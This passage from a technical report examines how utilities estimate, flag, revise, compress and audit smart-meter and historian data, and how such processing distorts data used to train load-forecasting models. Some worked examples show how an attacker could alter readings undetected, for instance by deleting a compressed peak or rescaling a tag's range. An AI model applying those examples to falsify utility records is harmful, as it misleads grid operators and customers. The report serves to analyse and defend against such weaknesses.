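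If a meter has lost one of three evenly loaded phases, multiplying every interval by 1.5 restores the total. If a meter records hourly values but the tariff requires 15-minute ones, the agent divides each hour into four equal parts, which removes all variation within the hour.

### Australia and Great Britain

Australian rules prefer another measurement to a calculation from history. AEMO's *Metrology Procedure* (2019), a version that took effect in May 2020, numbers each kind of "substitution". The main ones for remotely read meters are:

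| Type | Source of the replacement value |
|---|---|
| 11 | A second "check" meter on the same connection or an equivalent one |
| 12 | A calculation from the other known flows at the same point in the network |
| 13 | SCADA measurements from a similar point |
| 14 | One similar day, usually the same weekday a week earlier |
| 15 | The average of the corresponding intervals in the preceding four weeks |
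| 17 | A straight line, for up to two hours |
| 19 | Zero, for example when the connection is switched off |

The data supplier must consider a check meter first and may use types 14 and above only if the first three types are impossible. Houses rarely have a second meter, so a gap in a household's data will usually be filled from history, as in California. Type 13 connects the two routes described at the start of this report, because a value that someone falsified at a substation sensor could enter the meter record as a replacement. Anyone who later compared the meter record with SCADA would find that they matched.

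Type 14 copies a single day, so it keeps the oven's full peak, though possibly at the wrong time. Type 15 smooths the data much as California's average does. A 2022 draft of AEMO's *Metrology Procedure* also lists a type for five-minute meters with no history.

The list of standard types had become too short for the number of smart meters, according to AEMO's *July 2023 Retail Electricity Market Procedures Consultation* (2023). If no standard type fitted, or if a gap lasted more than 15 days (7 for the largest sites), the data company needed the retailer and the network company to agree, often by email, which delayed bills. AEMO proposed new types that would copy readings from the same season of the previous year, average readings from days after the gap, or scale up readings from a meter with a failed phase. Version 7.8 of the procedure included the results of this review, according to AEMO's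 *November 2024 Consolidation* (2024).

Australia also has older meters that give only a running total, typically read every 90 days. For market settlement, AEMO spreads this total over five-minute intervals in proportion to an area-wide load profile. The profile can contain positive and negative values, and if they nearly cancel, the calculation divides by a very small number. With profile values of 2.0, −1.0 and −0.9, which sum to 0.1, a reading of 10 kWh becomes 200, −100 and −90 kWh. These interval values are unrealistic, even though they add up to the correct total. AEMO's *Retail Market Improvements* describes a planned minimum value for the profile to remove these spikes.

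Great Britain's new half-hourly system relies more on other customers' usage. Elexon, which administers the market's settlement rules, covers estimation for smart meters in *BSCP701* (2025), since replaced by a later version. In outline, the company handling the data takes the energy recorded between two register readings and spreads it over the half-hours according to a "load shape", the average pattern for similar customers. If a house used 9 kWh in a day and the shape puts 5% of daily usage between 18:00 and 18:30, that half-hour gets 0.45 kWh. Because the shape comes from many homes, an altered interval in one customer's history has little effect on the estimate, but a false register reading changes every half-hour in the period.

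### How much of the data is estimated

California's 1999 limits give an idea of how much estimation regulators would accept. At the limit of 1% of all data, the average customer would have about 29 estimated 15-minute intervals a month, or about seven hours. The alternative limit of 10% of accounts doesn't cap estimates within an account, so in principle a tenth of the data could be estimated.

These are upper limits, and actual shares may have been much lower. In Australia, AEMO said in 2023 that requests to approve substitutions had "risen dramatically" in recent years, but it didn't give a share of intervals or bills. One cause was that technicians couldn't get into premises promptly to repair communications faults.

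Estimated readings are likely to cluster where radio coverage is poor or a collector has failed, so a utility's overall share of estimates might greatly understate their share in the data used to train a model of one feeder.

### Smoother data than real usage

Estimates made by averaging readings from several days vary less than the readings themselves. If usage at 18:00 varies independently from week to week with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of three such readings has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or 42% less. A forecasting model trained on many of these averages will underestimate how much demand can differ from its forecast.

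Some of these errors cancel out across customers, but weather affects everyone at once. Suppose a collector fails on the hot evening in the example, and the readings from 1,000 houses are lost. Each house used 15.1 kWh, but the unscaled estimate is 12.1 kWh. The training data is then short by 3,000 kWh over four hours, an average of 750 kW, on the kind of evening when an accurate forecast matters most. The CPUC's monthly rules let agents base estimates on similar customers' usage the day before, as in the high/low check, but its interval rules do not.

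Estimates can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an analyst trains a model on the three reference days and tests it on June 2, the values treated as correct for that evening are averages of values in the training data.

### How an altered reading spreads

A false reading that passes validation counts as valid, so the agent can use that day as a reference. In the previous section, a night-time interval of 0.15 kWh arrived as 1.50 and passed both the sum and spike checks. If that happened on May 26 and the readings for the same night hours are missing on June 2, the estimate for that interval is

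$$\frac{0.15 + 1.50 + 0.15}{3} = 0.60$$

A third of the original 1.35 kWh error, 0.45 kWh, has carried over into a second day. The estimate is four times the actual usage.

A deliberate change has the same effect. Suppose someone moves 1.6 kWh from the evening of May 26 into the night, as in the poisoning example at the start of this report. The estimate for the evening of June 2 is then $1.6/3 = 0.53$ kWh too low. If all three reference days were altered in the same way, it is too low by the full 1.6 kWh. When history is short, an error in one day has a larger effect, because half of it enters the estimate if there are two reference days and all of it if there is one. Australia's type 14 also passes on the whole error, since it copies a single day.

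One altered day can affect several estimates. If a meter stops communicating for eight weeks, each of the eight missing Tuesdays is estimated from the average of the last three valid ones. An error on one of those three days adds about 2.7 times its own size ($8 \times 1/3$) to the record. Scaling the estimates to a good register reading would correct the total but leave the shape distorted.

### True readings replaced by guesses

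Validation can also reject a correct reading. Suppose a house uses 3.00 kWh in one interval and the reading fails the spike check. The agent may read the meter again, and if the value is the same, an employee looks for a similar pattern on similar days and may ask the customer about it. If none of this explains the spike, the agent must estimate the interval. If the intervals before and after it are both 0.30 kWh, straight-line interpolation gives 0.30 kWh, a tenth of the actual usage.

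Rare events are the most likely to be lost when an estimate replaces a rejected reading, because the customer's history often has no matching day. The resulting error may be small on a bill, but the lost readings may be the most useful ones for a model that predicts when a transformer will overload. An analyst can still recover them if the MDM keeps the original values, as Oracle's does.

An attacker can cause the same loss without forging a plausible reading, by blocking messages or corrupting them so badly that they fail validation. The utility then replaces the real usage with an average of past days. If the meter still holds the data, the utility can collect it later, and AEMO requires companies to replace a substituted value once the actual reading becomes available.

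### No estimates from estimates

To keep errors from compounding, California allows the agent to base estimates only on valid intervals, never on estimated ones. Otherwise, an estimate for one Tuesday could be used to estimate the next, and a long gap would gradually fill with estimates based on other estimates.

The safeguard depends entirely on how readings are labeled. An altered reading is labeled valid if it passes every check, or if it fails but an employee wrongly verifies it. The zeros that an agent reports while a meter is in test mode are also labeled valid, so an artificial hour of no usage could lower a later estimate by a third.

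The ban also applies only to estimation, so when the agent checks this year's usage against last year's, the historical average can include estimated intervals. For "calculated" data, which covers unmetered equipment such as street lights, Australia's 2020 procedure bars companies from building on earlier substitutions. It has no equivalent ban for metered customers.

The rule no longer applies once the readings leave the MDM, so an analyst who fills the remaining gaps in a training extract can average estimated days with measured ones. Even without that step, a load forecast trained on the extract is based partly on estimated readings.

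## Manual edits, quality flags and revised meter data

Software can reject a reading and calculate an estimate, but an employee often decides which to keep. The MDM puts failed readings in an exception queue, where the employee can accept each reading or replace it with an estimate. Some systems also let the employee enter a different number.

In Oracle's MDM, the utility decides which failures need a person's attention. Suppose a reading of 3.00 kWh fails the spike check. If the utility has classed this failure as "info", the MDM records it and finalizes the reading anyway. If the class is "issue", the MDM runs the remaining rules and then holds the reading until someone deals with it. If the class is "terminate", the MDM stops the process immediately, without running the remaining rules. The same spike might therefore be reviewed at one utility but not at another. The MDM keeps a record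 of the failure even after an employee has resolved it.

### From reread to field visit

The easiest response to a failed check is to read the meter again. If a garbled message caused the failure, the second copy will usually be different. For monthly readings, the CPUC lets the agent assume that a reading is correct if an immediate second reading gives the same number. This works well when a meter reader has misread a dial, but not when the meter stores a false value, because the second reading will be false too.

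If rereading doesn't resolve the failure, an employee inspects the data. After a failed sum check, they look for a wrong multiplier or a meter that was replaced between the two register readings, since either would make the intervals disagree with the register. If they find neither, they look at the readings, and data that "seems reasonable" can count as verified. The CPUC doesn't define "reasonable", but it suggests comparing the data with the customer's history when there is no register reading. After a failed high/low check, a trend in the right direction over recent months can be enough to verify the data. The employee may also accept the part of the month that looks normal and reject the rest.

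This kind of judgment favors readings that look ordinary. If someone moves 1.6 kWh from the evening into the night, the data look as if the household ran its dryer late. A real but very unusual peak is more likely to arouse suspicion.

The last step is a field visit. Seattle's city utility has a written procedure for these visits in Filby's *Field Meter Investigation*. In California, if the technician finds a fault in the meter, the agent must estimate the affected readings and correct any it has already published for earlier months. The agent must also use estimates if nobody can visit before it has to publish the data. If the meter passes the test, the agent may treat the data as verified.

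That last rule assumes that if a meter works, its readings are correct. Suppose someone at the head-end lowers a day's intervals by 5 kWh. The sum check fails, an employee finds the data odd, and a technician tests the meter and finds nothing wrong. The agent may then mark the false intervals as verified, even though they still disagree with the register. The rules don't require further investigation, though a careful employee would keep looking.

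### How many exceptions staff handle

How carefully reviewers check each exception depends partly on how many there are. If a utility checks 1 million meters daily and 0.1% fail validation, it has 1,000 exceptions a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. After a storm or a faulty software update, the number could be several times higher, and reviewers might be tempted to approve all exceptions of one type together. An altered reading in such a batch would be marked as verified without anyone having looked at it.

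It is unclear how often utilities release exceptions in bulk, though they can monitor the workload. Oracle's *Meter* describes reports that show which VEE rules generate the most exceptions and which customers have the most errors. Energy Central, a website for utility workers, recommends tracking how many records the MDM holds or rejects, how long repairs take and how many bad records reach customers' bills. None of these measures would show whether staff reviewed the exceptions carefully or released them in bulk.

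### The label on each reading

After this process, every interval in California has a status.

| Status | How a reading gets it |
|---|---|
| Raw | It has not been through VEE |
| Valid | It passed every required check, or it failed one and the agent verified it |
| Verified | It failed at least one check, but the agent decided that it represents actual usage |
| Estimated | The agent calculated it because the raw reading was not valid |
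| Adjusted | The agent had already published it, then rescaled it because of a problem with the meter |

Verified data is a kind of valid data, so the agent can base later estimates on it. The difference between "estimated" and "adjusted" can depend only on whether the agent had already published the reading. If a meter has lost one of its three phases, whoever investigated it gives the agent a period and a scaling factor, such as 1.5. The agent multiplies every reading in that period by the factor, then marks the readings it had already published as adjusted and the others as estimated.

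For each interval, the agent must also record which checks the reading failed and whether an employee verified it. If the reading is an estimate, the agent must also record which of nine listed methods it used. The methods are straight-line estimates, reference days with and without scaling, load profiles, manual estimates and several corrections for wrong clocks or interval lengths.

If the agent replaced the 3.00 kWh spike with a straight-line estimate, the record would show a failed spike check and the estimation method. If an employee accepted the spike, the record would show the failed check and a manual verification. The record-keeping rule doesn't require the employee's name, the time of the decision or the reason for it. Someone reviewing the record a year later may not be able to tell whether the employee called the customer or just glanced at a graph.

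### How an MDM stores a change

Oracle's MDM keeps more detail, with separate condition codes (its name for quality flags) for the values before and after VEE, according to *About Initial Measurement Data*. A lost reading might be 0 with the condition "Missing" before VEE and 0.50 kWh with "System Estimated" afterward. In "legacy" mode, the initial record holds both values. In "direct" mode, the MDM processes readings in memory and stores the original value next to the final one only if VEE changed something.

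The table of final measurements, which the utility uses for billing, holds only one value for each meter channel and time, according to Oracle's *About Final Measurements*. Employees can't edit this value directly. Instead, they enter the number in a separate initial measurement, called a manual override. The MDM then applies any rules the utility has chosen for manual entries, and the result can replace the final measurement.

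Oracle's *Legacy Measurement Processing* explains that employees edit a manual override before VEE runs. The "pre-VEE" value in such a record may therefore be a number that somebody typed. To see what the meter sent, an analyst may have to find the original initial measurement, which the utility could have archived or deleted.

A configurable rule determines whether a new value replaces the old one. According to Oracle's *Final Measurement Replacement*, the rule can depend on the size of the change and the condition of both values. Utilities commonly use it to ignore trivial changes, so customers don't get a corrected bill over a few cents. If a utility sets the minimum change at 0.1 kWh and has estimated an interval at 0.60 kWh, a real reading of 0.65 kWh that arrives a week later will not replace the estimate.

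The rule can also stop new readings from replacing manual edits. This is useful if an employee has corrected a known fault and the meter then sends the faulty reading again. But it would also stop the true reading from replacing a malicious edit.

Condition codes have six digits, and a higher number means better "perceived quality". Codes from 300000 to 499999 are for estimates, and those from 500000 up are for regular measurements, including "superior" ones from 900000 up. An employee can raise a register reading to a condition called "Super" to resolve some errors that occur when a register passes its maximum and restarts at zero. One of Oracle's examples for the replacement rule uses the same condition to stop a regular reading from replacing a smoothed spike. An analyst who selects codes of 500000 and above to get only measured values could therefore also get smoothed values.

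Readings that a utility transfers from an older system don't go through VEE, because Oracle expects them to be final. If the utility changed its MDM in 2022, for example, the quality of its earlier data depends on the old system's checks and on whether anyone altered the data during the transfer.

### Records and audits in Australia

Australia has detailed rules on what metering data providers, the companies that collect and process readings for the electricity market, must keep. The version of AEMO's *Service Level Procedure* (2025) that took effect in July 2025 sets out their duties. AEMO has since posted later versions on its *Metering procedures, guidelines and processes* page.

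The provider must record when each reading entered its database and give the reading a quality flag. If the value is a substitute, the provider adds one code for the method and one for the reason. Reason code 37, for instance, means the meter was being replaced. The database must have a full audit trail and version control for readings, flags, substitution types and meter alarms. Providers must keep this history for at least seven years so that they can reproduce any past output from its source data.

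Each user needs their own user ID and password, and only nominated administrators may access the underlying database tables. A provider that hires a subcontractor remains liable for the subcontractor's mistakes and must be able to show an auditor that the work followed the rules.

The provider must review failed validations promptly and deliver either the reading or a substitute within two business days of receiving the reading. If later information proves that the original reading was valid, the provider has two more business days to deliver it. If the provider finds that it has sent incorrect data, it must normally send corrected data to everyone affected within one business day.

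AEMO first audits a provider about six months after accreditation and then every six months, or once a year if the results have been satisfactory. It gives at least 30 business days' notice, and the provider pays for the audit. AEMO can also audit a provider at any time, including at the request of a company in the market.

The scheduled reviews give negative assurance, meaning the auditor reports finding no sign of a breach. This is weaker than confirming that the provider complied. A provider with 1 million five-minute meters would receive 288 million values a day. Auditors can check whether the provider's system records edits, but they could examine only a tiny fraction of the edited values.

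### Several versions of one interval

Bills and market settlements are due before every reading is final, so utilities use the best value they have and correct it later. In the previous section's example, a house used 1.00 kWh from 17:45 to 18:00, but the reading was lost and linear interpolation gave an estimate of 0.50 kWh. Suppose this happened on June 2. The record for that interval could then change several times.

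| Date | Event | Value (kWh) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3 | The reading is missing, so the agent estimates it | 0.50 | Estimated |
| June 10 | The meter reconnects and sends its stored reading | 1.00 | Valid |
| July 15 | The agent applies a scaling factor of 1.5 that was meant for another customer | 1.50 | Adjusted |
| August 20 | The agent finds the mistake and restores the reading | 1.00 | Valid |

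The sum check might not reveal the mistake in July, because this kind of correction scales the register readings as well as the intervals. The customer might notice the higher bill, but the June estimate might never have appeared on a bill.

In Australia, revisions follow a schedule. AEMO sets these minimum targets for remotely read meters:

| Stage | Share of data that AEMO must receive | Share that must be actual or a final substitute |
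|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | 98% | 95% |
| Final | 99% | 98% |
| First revision, about 4 months | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Second revision, about 6 months | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Two revisions follow the "final" stage. The last column combines flag A, for actual readings, with flag F, for substitutes that the provider treats as final. A provider could therefore meet the 99.9% target with many calculated values, as long as it had marked them F.

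Some values marked F are deliberately artificial. Suppose a technician replaces an old meter that recorded only a running total with an interval meter at 14:00. The provider assigns the old meter's last reading to the end of the previous day, then fills the new meter's record from midnight to 14:00 with zeros marked F. The total energy is right, but the household appears to have used nothing for 14 hours. With five-minute intervals, this adds 168 false zeros to the record. If a utility replaces most of the meters in a neighborhood in the same month, a forecasting model's training data could contain thousands of them.

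The rules applied to readings can also change. Oracle's *Understanding VEE Rules* gives the example of a utility that raises its spike tolerance from 1.2 to 1.5 on a certain date. The MDM still applies the old tolerance to readings from before that date, even if it processes them later. Each reading therefore gets the same test whenever it is processed, but an extract covering several years will contain readings that passed different tests.

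### What an edit record proves

Suppose the audit trail for the July 15 change shows the account that made it, the time, the old value of 1.00 and the new value of 1.50. If nobody has tampered with the trail, it proves that someone used an authorized account to make the change. In August, the agent can use the old value to undo the mistake.

The entry doesn't prove that 1.50 is correct. The value is wrong, even though an authorized employee entered it through the normal process. A reason code wouldn't show whether the value is correct either, because it only records which reason the employee chose. To check a change, someone has to look at other evidence, such as the technician's test report, the readings still stored in the meter or the customer's account of what they were doing that evening.

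The entry also doesn't prove who made the edit. An intruder with a stolen password leaves the same record as the employee who owns the account, and individual accounts help identify the editor only if employees don't share them. A database administrator might be able to change a value without leaving an entry, because the software that writes the audit trail may not detect changes made directly in the tables. AEMO's limit on who can access the tables reduces the number of people who could do this.

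### What gets lost in a training extract

A simple training extract has columns only for the meter, the time and the energy used, so 0.50 kWh looks the same whether a meter measured it, an agent estimated it or an employee typed it in. An analyst can't exclude the estimates, give them less weight or check whether an unusual pattern comes mainly from edited values.

The values a model learns from also depend on when its training data was extracted. Three models trained on extracts made on June 5, June 20 and August 1 would learn that the house used 0.50, 1.00 and 1.50 kWh in the same interval. If the utility later discovered that an intruder had used an employee's account between July 10 and July 20, it would want to know which models had learned from readings the intruder changed. The MDM's audit trail might list those readings, but if nobody recorded when each extract was made, the utility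 couldn't tell whether a model had used the old or new values. In Australia, the provider's seven-year history should make it possible to reconstruct an extract, but only if the modeling team recorded its date and which meters it covered.

Quality flags can be lost when an analyst adds readings together, even if the original data included them. For a feeder forecast, the analyst sums each hour's readings from perhaps 1,000 homes. If 300 of those readings are estimates, neither "valid" nor "estimated" describes the total. To preserve this information, the analyst would have to store the share of estimated energy with each sum.

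Dropping the version dates can also make a model look better than it is. An analyst who tests a forecast on last year's data will probably use readings that have been through months of corrections. In daily use, the same model runs on yesterday's readings, in which many gaps are still filled with temporary estimates. If the extract doesn't show when each value arrived, the analyst can't recreate the data the model would have had on a given day.

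## How historians collect, compress and return measurements

An MDM keeps a value for every interval, whereas a historian discards many of the measurements it receives. When a user requests a value for a time that has none stored, the historian usually calculates one. A training extract from a historian may therefore consist mostly of calculated values, even if no equipment failed and nobody edited anything.

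The details below come from three commercial products: AVEVA's PI System, AVEVA Historian and GE's Historian. Each utility chooses its own settings, often separately for each tag.

### Sending only the changes

The first filter is in the interface program that copies values from the control system. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* describes how it works in PI. The interface compares each new value with the last one it sent and does not send the new value if the difference is within a set range called the deadband. Suppose the deadband for a feeder's current is 3 amperes and the last value sent was 360. The interface does not send readings of 361, 362 and 359 when they arrive. If the next reading is 366, it sends 366 together with the previous reading, 359. Without the 359, a graph would show a slow climb from 360 instead of a sudden jump.

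PI's default deadband is 0.1% of the tag's span (the range it covers), according to AVEVA's *PI System Administration* (2022). For a tag that runs from 0 to 600 A, this is 0.6 A. After 10 minutes without a report, the interface sends the next value even if it hasn't changed.

The same deadband setting can have different effects in different systems. In GE's *Tag Configuration*, a deadband of 20 units extends 10 units to each side of the last value, so after a reading of 50 the collector reports only values above 60 or below 40. Some data sources apply the full 20 units on each side, which doubles the range of values ignored.

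### Swinging-door compression

Values that pass the deadband go through a second filter, which Edgar Bristol patented in the 1980s for Foxboro, a maker of control equipment. The historian can drop any points that lie close to a straight line between two end points, because the end points are enough to redraw the line. Bristol's *Data compression for display and storage* describes two doors that swing open to admit each new point, so the method is called swinging door compression.

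PI's version, described in AVEVA's *Compression testing*, needs only three values at a time: the last archived value $x_A$, the most recent value (the "snapshot") $x_S$, and the new value $x_N$. The utility sets a compression deviation $E$.

1. The historian calculates the lowest and highest slopes that a line from the archived value may have:

$$s_{\min} = \frac{x_S - E - x_A}{t_S - t_A}, \qquad s_{\max} = \frac{x_S + E - x_A}{t_S - t_A}$$

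2. When a new value arrives, it calculates the slope from the archived value to the new one, $(x_N - x_A)/(t_N - t_A)$.
3. If this slope is within the limits, the historian discards the snapshot, and the new value becomes the snapshot. It then recalculates the limits, which may become narrower but never wider.
4. If the slope is outside the limits, the historian archives the snapshot and starts again from there.

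Suppose the feeder's tag receives one reading a minute and $E$ is 6 A, or 1% of the span. AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* suggests 1% or 2% as a starting point for transmitters, although the default is 0.2%. Each of the eight readings below differs from the one before it by more than 3 A, so all eight pass the deadband.

| Minute | Reading (A) | Slope from last archived value | Limits | Result |
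|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | | | Archive 360 |
| 1 | 365 | | | Hold 365 as the snapshot |
| 2 | 361 | 0.50 | −1 to 11 | Discard 365 |
| 3 | 368 | 2.67 | −1 to 3.5 | Discard 361 |
| 4 | 372 | 3.00 | 0.67 to 3.5 | Discard 368 |
| 5 | 398 | 7.60 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Archive 372 |
| 6 | 380 | 4.00 | 20 to 32 | Archive 398 |
| 7 | 384 | −7.00 | −24 to −12 | Archive 380 |

The archive now holds 360, 372, 398 and 380 A, and the snapshot is 384 A. The archive includes the peak at minute 5 but not the dip at minute 2. Linear interpolation between 360 and 372 A gives 366 A at minute 2, which is 5 A more than the sensor measured.

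AVEVA's case for compression is that it saves space and speeds up queries. AVEVA's *Compression guidelines* adds that PI archives only values it actually received and that compression "does not cause loss of significant data". (In Bristol's patent, by contrast, the end of a segment can be a calculated point.)

What counts as significant depends on how someone uses the data later. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, tested the method on three series of flow measurements from BP plants, each covering almost three hours at 10-second intervals. Compression shifted the averages slightly and reduced the variance. At compression factors above 3, where the archive kept fewer than one value in three, it also made two of the series look nonlinear when they weren't. Thornhill and colleagues recommended analyzing only data with a factor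 of 3 or less, and doing so cautiously. In a set of 21 tags from another company's archive, only five met this limit, and the highest factor was about 94.

These were chemical and oil processes, and a feeder's current may compress differently. Storage has also become much cheaper, and Thornhill and colleagues already knew of historians that had stopped compressing. But PI still turns compression on by default, and AVEVA's *Learn about compression configuration* warns that the default deviation is probably wrong for some of the tags its software creates automatically.

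An analyst who receives only an extract can test it for compression by looking for values interpolated along a straight line. Each such value is the average of its two neighbors, so $x_{i+1} - 2x_i + x_{i-1} = 0$. Real measurements rarely satisfy this equation for many values in a row. If 900 of 1,000 values satisfy it, the archive probably held about 100 points, a compression factor of 10.

### Time stamps and quality codes

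Each stored value has a time stamp, which can come from the device that measured it or from the program that collected it. GE uses the collection program's time by default. With that setting, if a slow connection delays the reading of 398 by two minutes, the historian records the peak at minute 7 instead of minute 5. This error matters when a model relates the current to events elsewhere on the grid.

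AVEVA Historian also stores two quality codes with each value, one from the data source and a more detailed one that the historian assigns (AVEVA, 2020). In the detailed code, 192 means good, 24 means that communication with the source failed, and 249 means that the value wasn't a number. The historian adds 512 if a value arrived out of sequence, so the code for a good value becomes 704. Users also see a third, simplified code in which 0 means good, whereas 0 in the detailed code means bad. An analyst who looks for good values by filtering the detailed code for 0 would therefore get bad ones.

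A good code means that the value arrived properly, but the value can still be wrong. If someone imports a file of typed numbers into AVEVA Historian, every number gets the detailed code 192 unless the file gives the quality as 24. A false current reading from a faulty transformer would also be coded "good" if the relay sent it without an error.

### Outages and late data

If the connection between the interface and the historian fails, PI's buffering software saves the values on the interface computer and sends them when the connection returns. It can keep saving values until the disk is full, but it can't save readings that never reached the interface, for example because the line to the substation was down.

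Until the saved values arrive, the historian answers queries without them. According to AVEVA's *Interpolated values*, PI returns the most recent value for times after the last record. If the connection fails at 10:00 with the feeder at 372 A, an extract made at noon could show exactly 372 A for two hours. The same query the next day would show how the current actually varied. As with revised meter readings, the analyst needs to know the date and time of the extract.

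Engineers can also backfill a gap, which means filling it later from another source, such as a relay's own memory. PI sends values older than the current snapshot straight to the archive without compressing them. If an engineer backfills two hours at one reading a minute, the archive gains 120 points, while two ordinary hours might have only 20. The backfilled period will look noisier than the rest, and a model could mistake this for a change in the load. Someone with permission to write data could use the same route to add a false reading with an old time stamp.

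AVEVA Historian separates original data from revisions, which correct or add to it. When a revision replaces an earlier value, the detailed code is 202 instead of 192.

### Two training series from one tag

PI users choose how the historian handles times between stored points. The options in AVEVA's *Archive Value function* include the previous value, the next value, a straight-line interpolation and exact matches only. Suppose two analysts each request one value a minute from the archive in the example, one using interpolation and the other the previous value.

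| Minute | Measured (A) | Interpolated (A) | Previous value (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| 1 | 365 | 363 | 360 |
| 2 | 361 | 366 | 360 |
| 3 | 368 | 369 | 360 |
| 4 | 372 | 372 | 372 |
| 5 | 398 | 398 | 398 |
| 6 | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 7 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| Average | 373.5 | 374.0 | 371.8 |

One model is trained on data in which the current rises steadily for four minutes, and the other on data in which it stays flat and then jumps. Both analysts wrote valid queries, although GE Vernova's *Sampling Modes* advises against repeating the last value, as the second query did, when the data is highly compressed.

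A third analyst might download only the five stored points and average them, which gives 378.8 A. That average is more than 5 A too high because compression keeps more points when the current is changing quickly, and here the current was also highest then. Someone who requests one value every four minutes gets 360 A and 372 A and misses the peak, while a query for the maximum finds it. The choice of query could affect a model that predicts when a cable will overheat more than the choice of algorithm does.

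Interpolation can also hide bad readings. In an example from GE's *Interpolated Sampling Mode*, a tag has four readings between 13:59 and 14:22, and the middle two are bad. If a user requests a single interpolated value for the half hour ending at 14:25, the historian returns 4.80 and rates its quality as 100% good, because the rating depends only on the quality at the end of the period.

In GE's historian, changing a tag's range can alter its old data if the tag uses the "scaled" data type, which saves space by storing each value as a percentage of the range. With a range of 0 to 600 A, a reading of 360 A is stored as 60%. If someone later lowers the upper limit to 500 A, the historian returns that reading as 300 A, and every other value in the tag's history also falls by a sixth. An attacker could therefore alter the history without editing any measurements.

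### Range, rate-of-change and stale-value checks

Historians make some checks themselves. If a utility has set an input range for a tag, GE's historian gives any value outside it a bad quality code. With a range of 0 to 4,096, a reading of 4,097 fails. This catches broken sensors and wiring faults, but it would miss a false reading of 300 A on a feeder carrying 360 A, because 300 A is well within any sensible range.

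Control systems can also raise an alarm when a value changes too fast. Swinging-door compression uses slopes only to decide which values to store. A sudden false jump is therefore more likely to enter the archive than a gradual false change.

PI has a tool that lists "stale" tags, which have received no value for a set time, such as four hours, and "bad" tags, whose latest value is an error code. The archive doesn't detect when a tag stops receiving values, so an administrator has to run the search and decide what to do about the results.

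A tag's value can also look more recent than it is. PI's interface for OPC, a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, can be set to receive values only when they change. If no new value arrives for a long time, the interface sends the previous one again with a new time stamp. AVEVA's *PI Interface for OPC DA* warns that this value "does not represent a real interaction" with the source, and advises users who need true readings to have the interface request them at regular intervals. Without those requests, a feeder tag that shows 360 A all afternoon could mean either that the load was steady or that the source had stopped sending updates.

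Billing data is much better protected than historian data. VEE counts the interval readings, compares their sum with a register reading and marks every estimate. A compressed historian tag has no expected number of values, and a current sensor has no running total to compare them with. If a reading looks wrong the next day, the utility usually can't retrieve it from the sensor again.

The closest US rule for operational data comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *TOP-010-1* (2015), a draft of a standard that later became mandatory, requires transmission operators to have a process for the quality of the real-time data they use to monitor and assess the grid, including criteria for judging that quality. FERC, the federal regulator that approves NERC's standards, describes the same duty for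 the organizations that balance supply and demand and those that oversee reliability across a region.

These requirements concern live data, and an operator could meet them without checking what the historian stored. They also don't cover most of the feeders that supply homes. No general US rule appears to require utilities to validate historian values the way California's rules require for billing data. A utility may do so voluntarily or under a contract, but an analyst can't assume it.

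### Testing a suspect series after compression

Compression discards evidence that an investigator might need. If someone questions the feeder's readings a month later, the archive will not contain 365, 361 or 368. Thornhill and colleagues describe such originals as "lost forever". A second historian that copies the first has the same gaps. AVEVA notes that when PI's buffering software runs on the interface computer, it does the compression test there. The server still receives the values that don't qualify for storage, but it keeps each one only until the next arrives and never writes it to the archive.

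Even people who saw the missing values may not find their disappearance suspicious. Points on a live PI graph can vanish when the user refreshes it, because the historian's compression has since removed them. AVEVA teaches administrators in its training course that this is normal.

Some small alterations leave no trace in the archive. If an attacker had lowered the reading at minute 3 from 368 to 365 before it reached the interface, the archive would be the same, and a model trained on it would be unaffected. If the attacker made a lasting change, such as lowering all eight readings by 2 A, the archive would keep the same points, each 2 A too low. This change is smaller than the deadband, so it looks like ordinary measurement noise, and the archive has no true values to compare it with.

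A larger alteration can cause the historian to discard the correct readings around it. Suppose the attacker changes the peak at minute 5 from 398 to 376 before compression. The readings from minute 4 onward are now 372, 376, 380 and 384, which form a straight line. The historian discards the first three, which are the false reading and the correct ones on either side of it. The archive then holds only 360, with 384 as the snapshot, and has no record of the peak.

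Someone with access to the archive could get a similar result by deleting 398 after the historian has stored it. Interpolation would then return 376 for minute 5. A missing interval in a meter's record would fail a check of the interval count, but gaps are normal in a compressed archive. An investigator might wonder why the historian had kept 372 and 380 when they lie so close to a straight line, but an earlier change in the compression settings could also explain that.

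## Audit trails and access controls on historians

In the previous section's last example, someone removed a feeder's peak by deleting a single value of 398 amperes. The historian's permissions and its place in the network determine whether that person could delete the value. The utility's ability to discover the deletion later depends mostly on the historian's audit trail.

Many audit features in today's historians meet the needs of drug makers. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug makers to keep time-stamped audit trails of who created, changed or deleted an electronic record, and a change must not hide the earlier information. AVEVA's *Audit Trail* (2023) quotes this rule and explains how the company's software can help a factory comply. No equivalent rule appears to cover electric utilities in general, so a utility usually decides for itself which of these features to switch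 on.

### One edit in PI

AVEVA's *Edit* (2024) shows what PI logs when a user named jsmith changes an archived value from 150 to 159, about 35 minutes after the value's timestamp of 11:23:25. The edit passes through PI's snapshot and archive subsystems, and each writes its own record.

| Field | Snapshot record | Archive record |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Edit attempt | Edit |
| User | jsmith | 0 |
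| Time of the edit | 11:58:56 | 11:58:56 |
| Time stamp | 11:23:25 | 11:58:56 |
| Value before | Empty | 150 |
| Value after | 159 | 159 |
| Flag | None listed | Changes from empty to S |

An investigator needs both records, because the user's name is only in the snapshot record and the old value is only in the archive record. The investigator has to match them by the time of the edit and the record number, which could be slow if a script changed thousands of values within a few seconds. AVEVA's *Audit log messages for archive and snapshot changes* (2024) also lists the name and the old value in different records, but it differs slightly from the example by listing the new value only in the snapshot record.

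PI sets an S flag, for "substituted", on any value that someone edits. Because PI stores the flag with the value, an analyst can include it in a training extract and see which values were edited without opening the audit trail. The flag doesn't show the old value, who changed it, or whether other values were deleted.

### Switching the audit trail on and off

Auditing in the PI historian is off by default, according to AVEVA's *Toggle auditing* (2025). To audit everything, an administrator changes the EnableAudit setting from 0 to −1 and restarts three subsystems. A utility that has never turned auditing on has no record of who changed a value or what the original value was.

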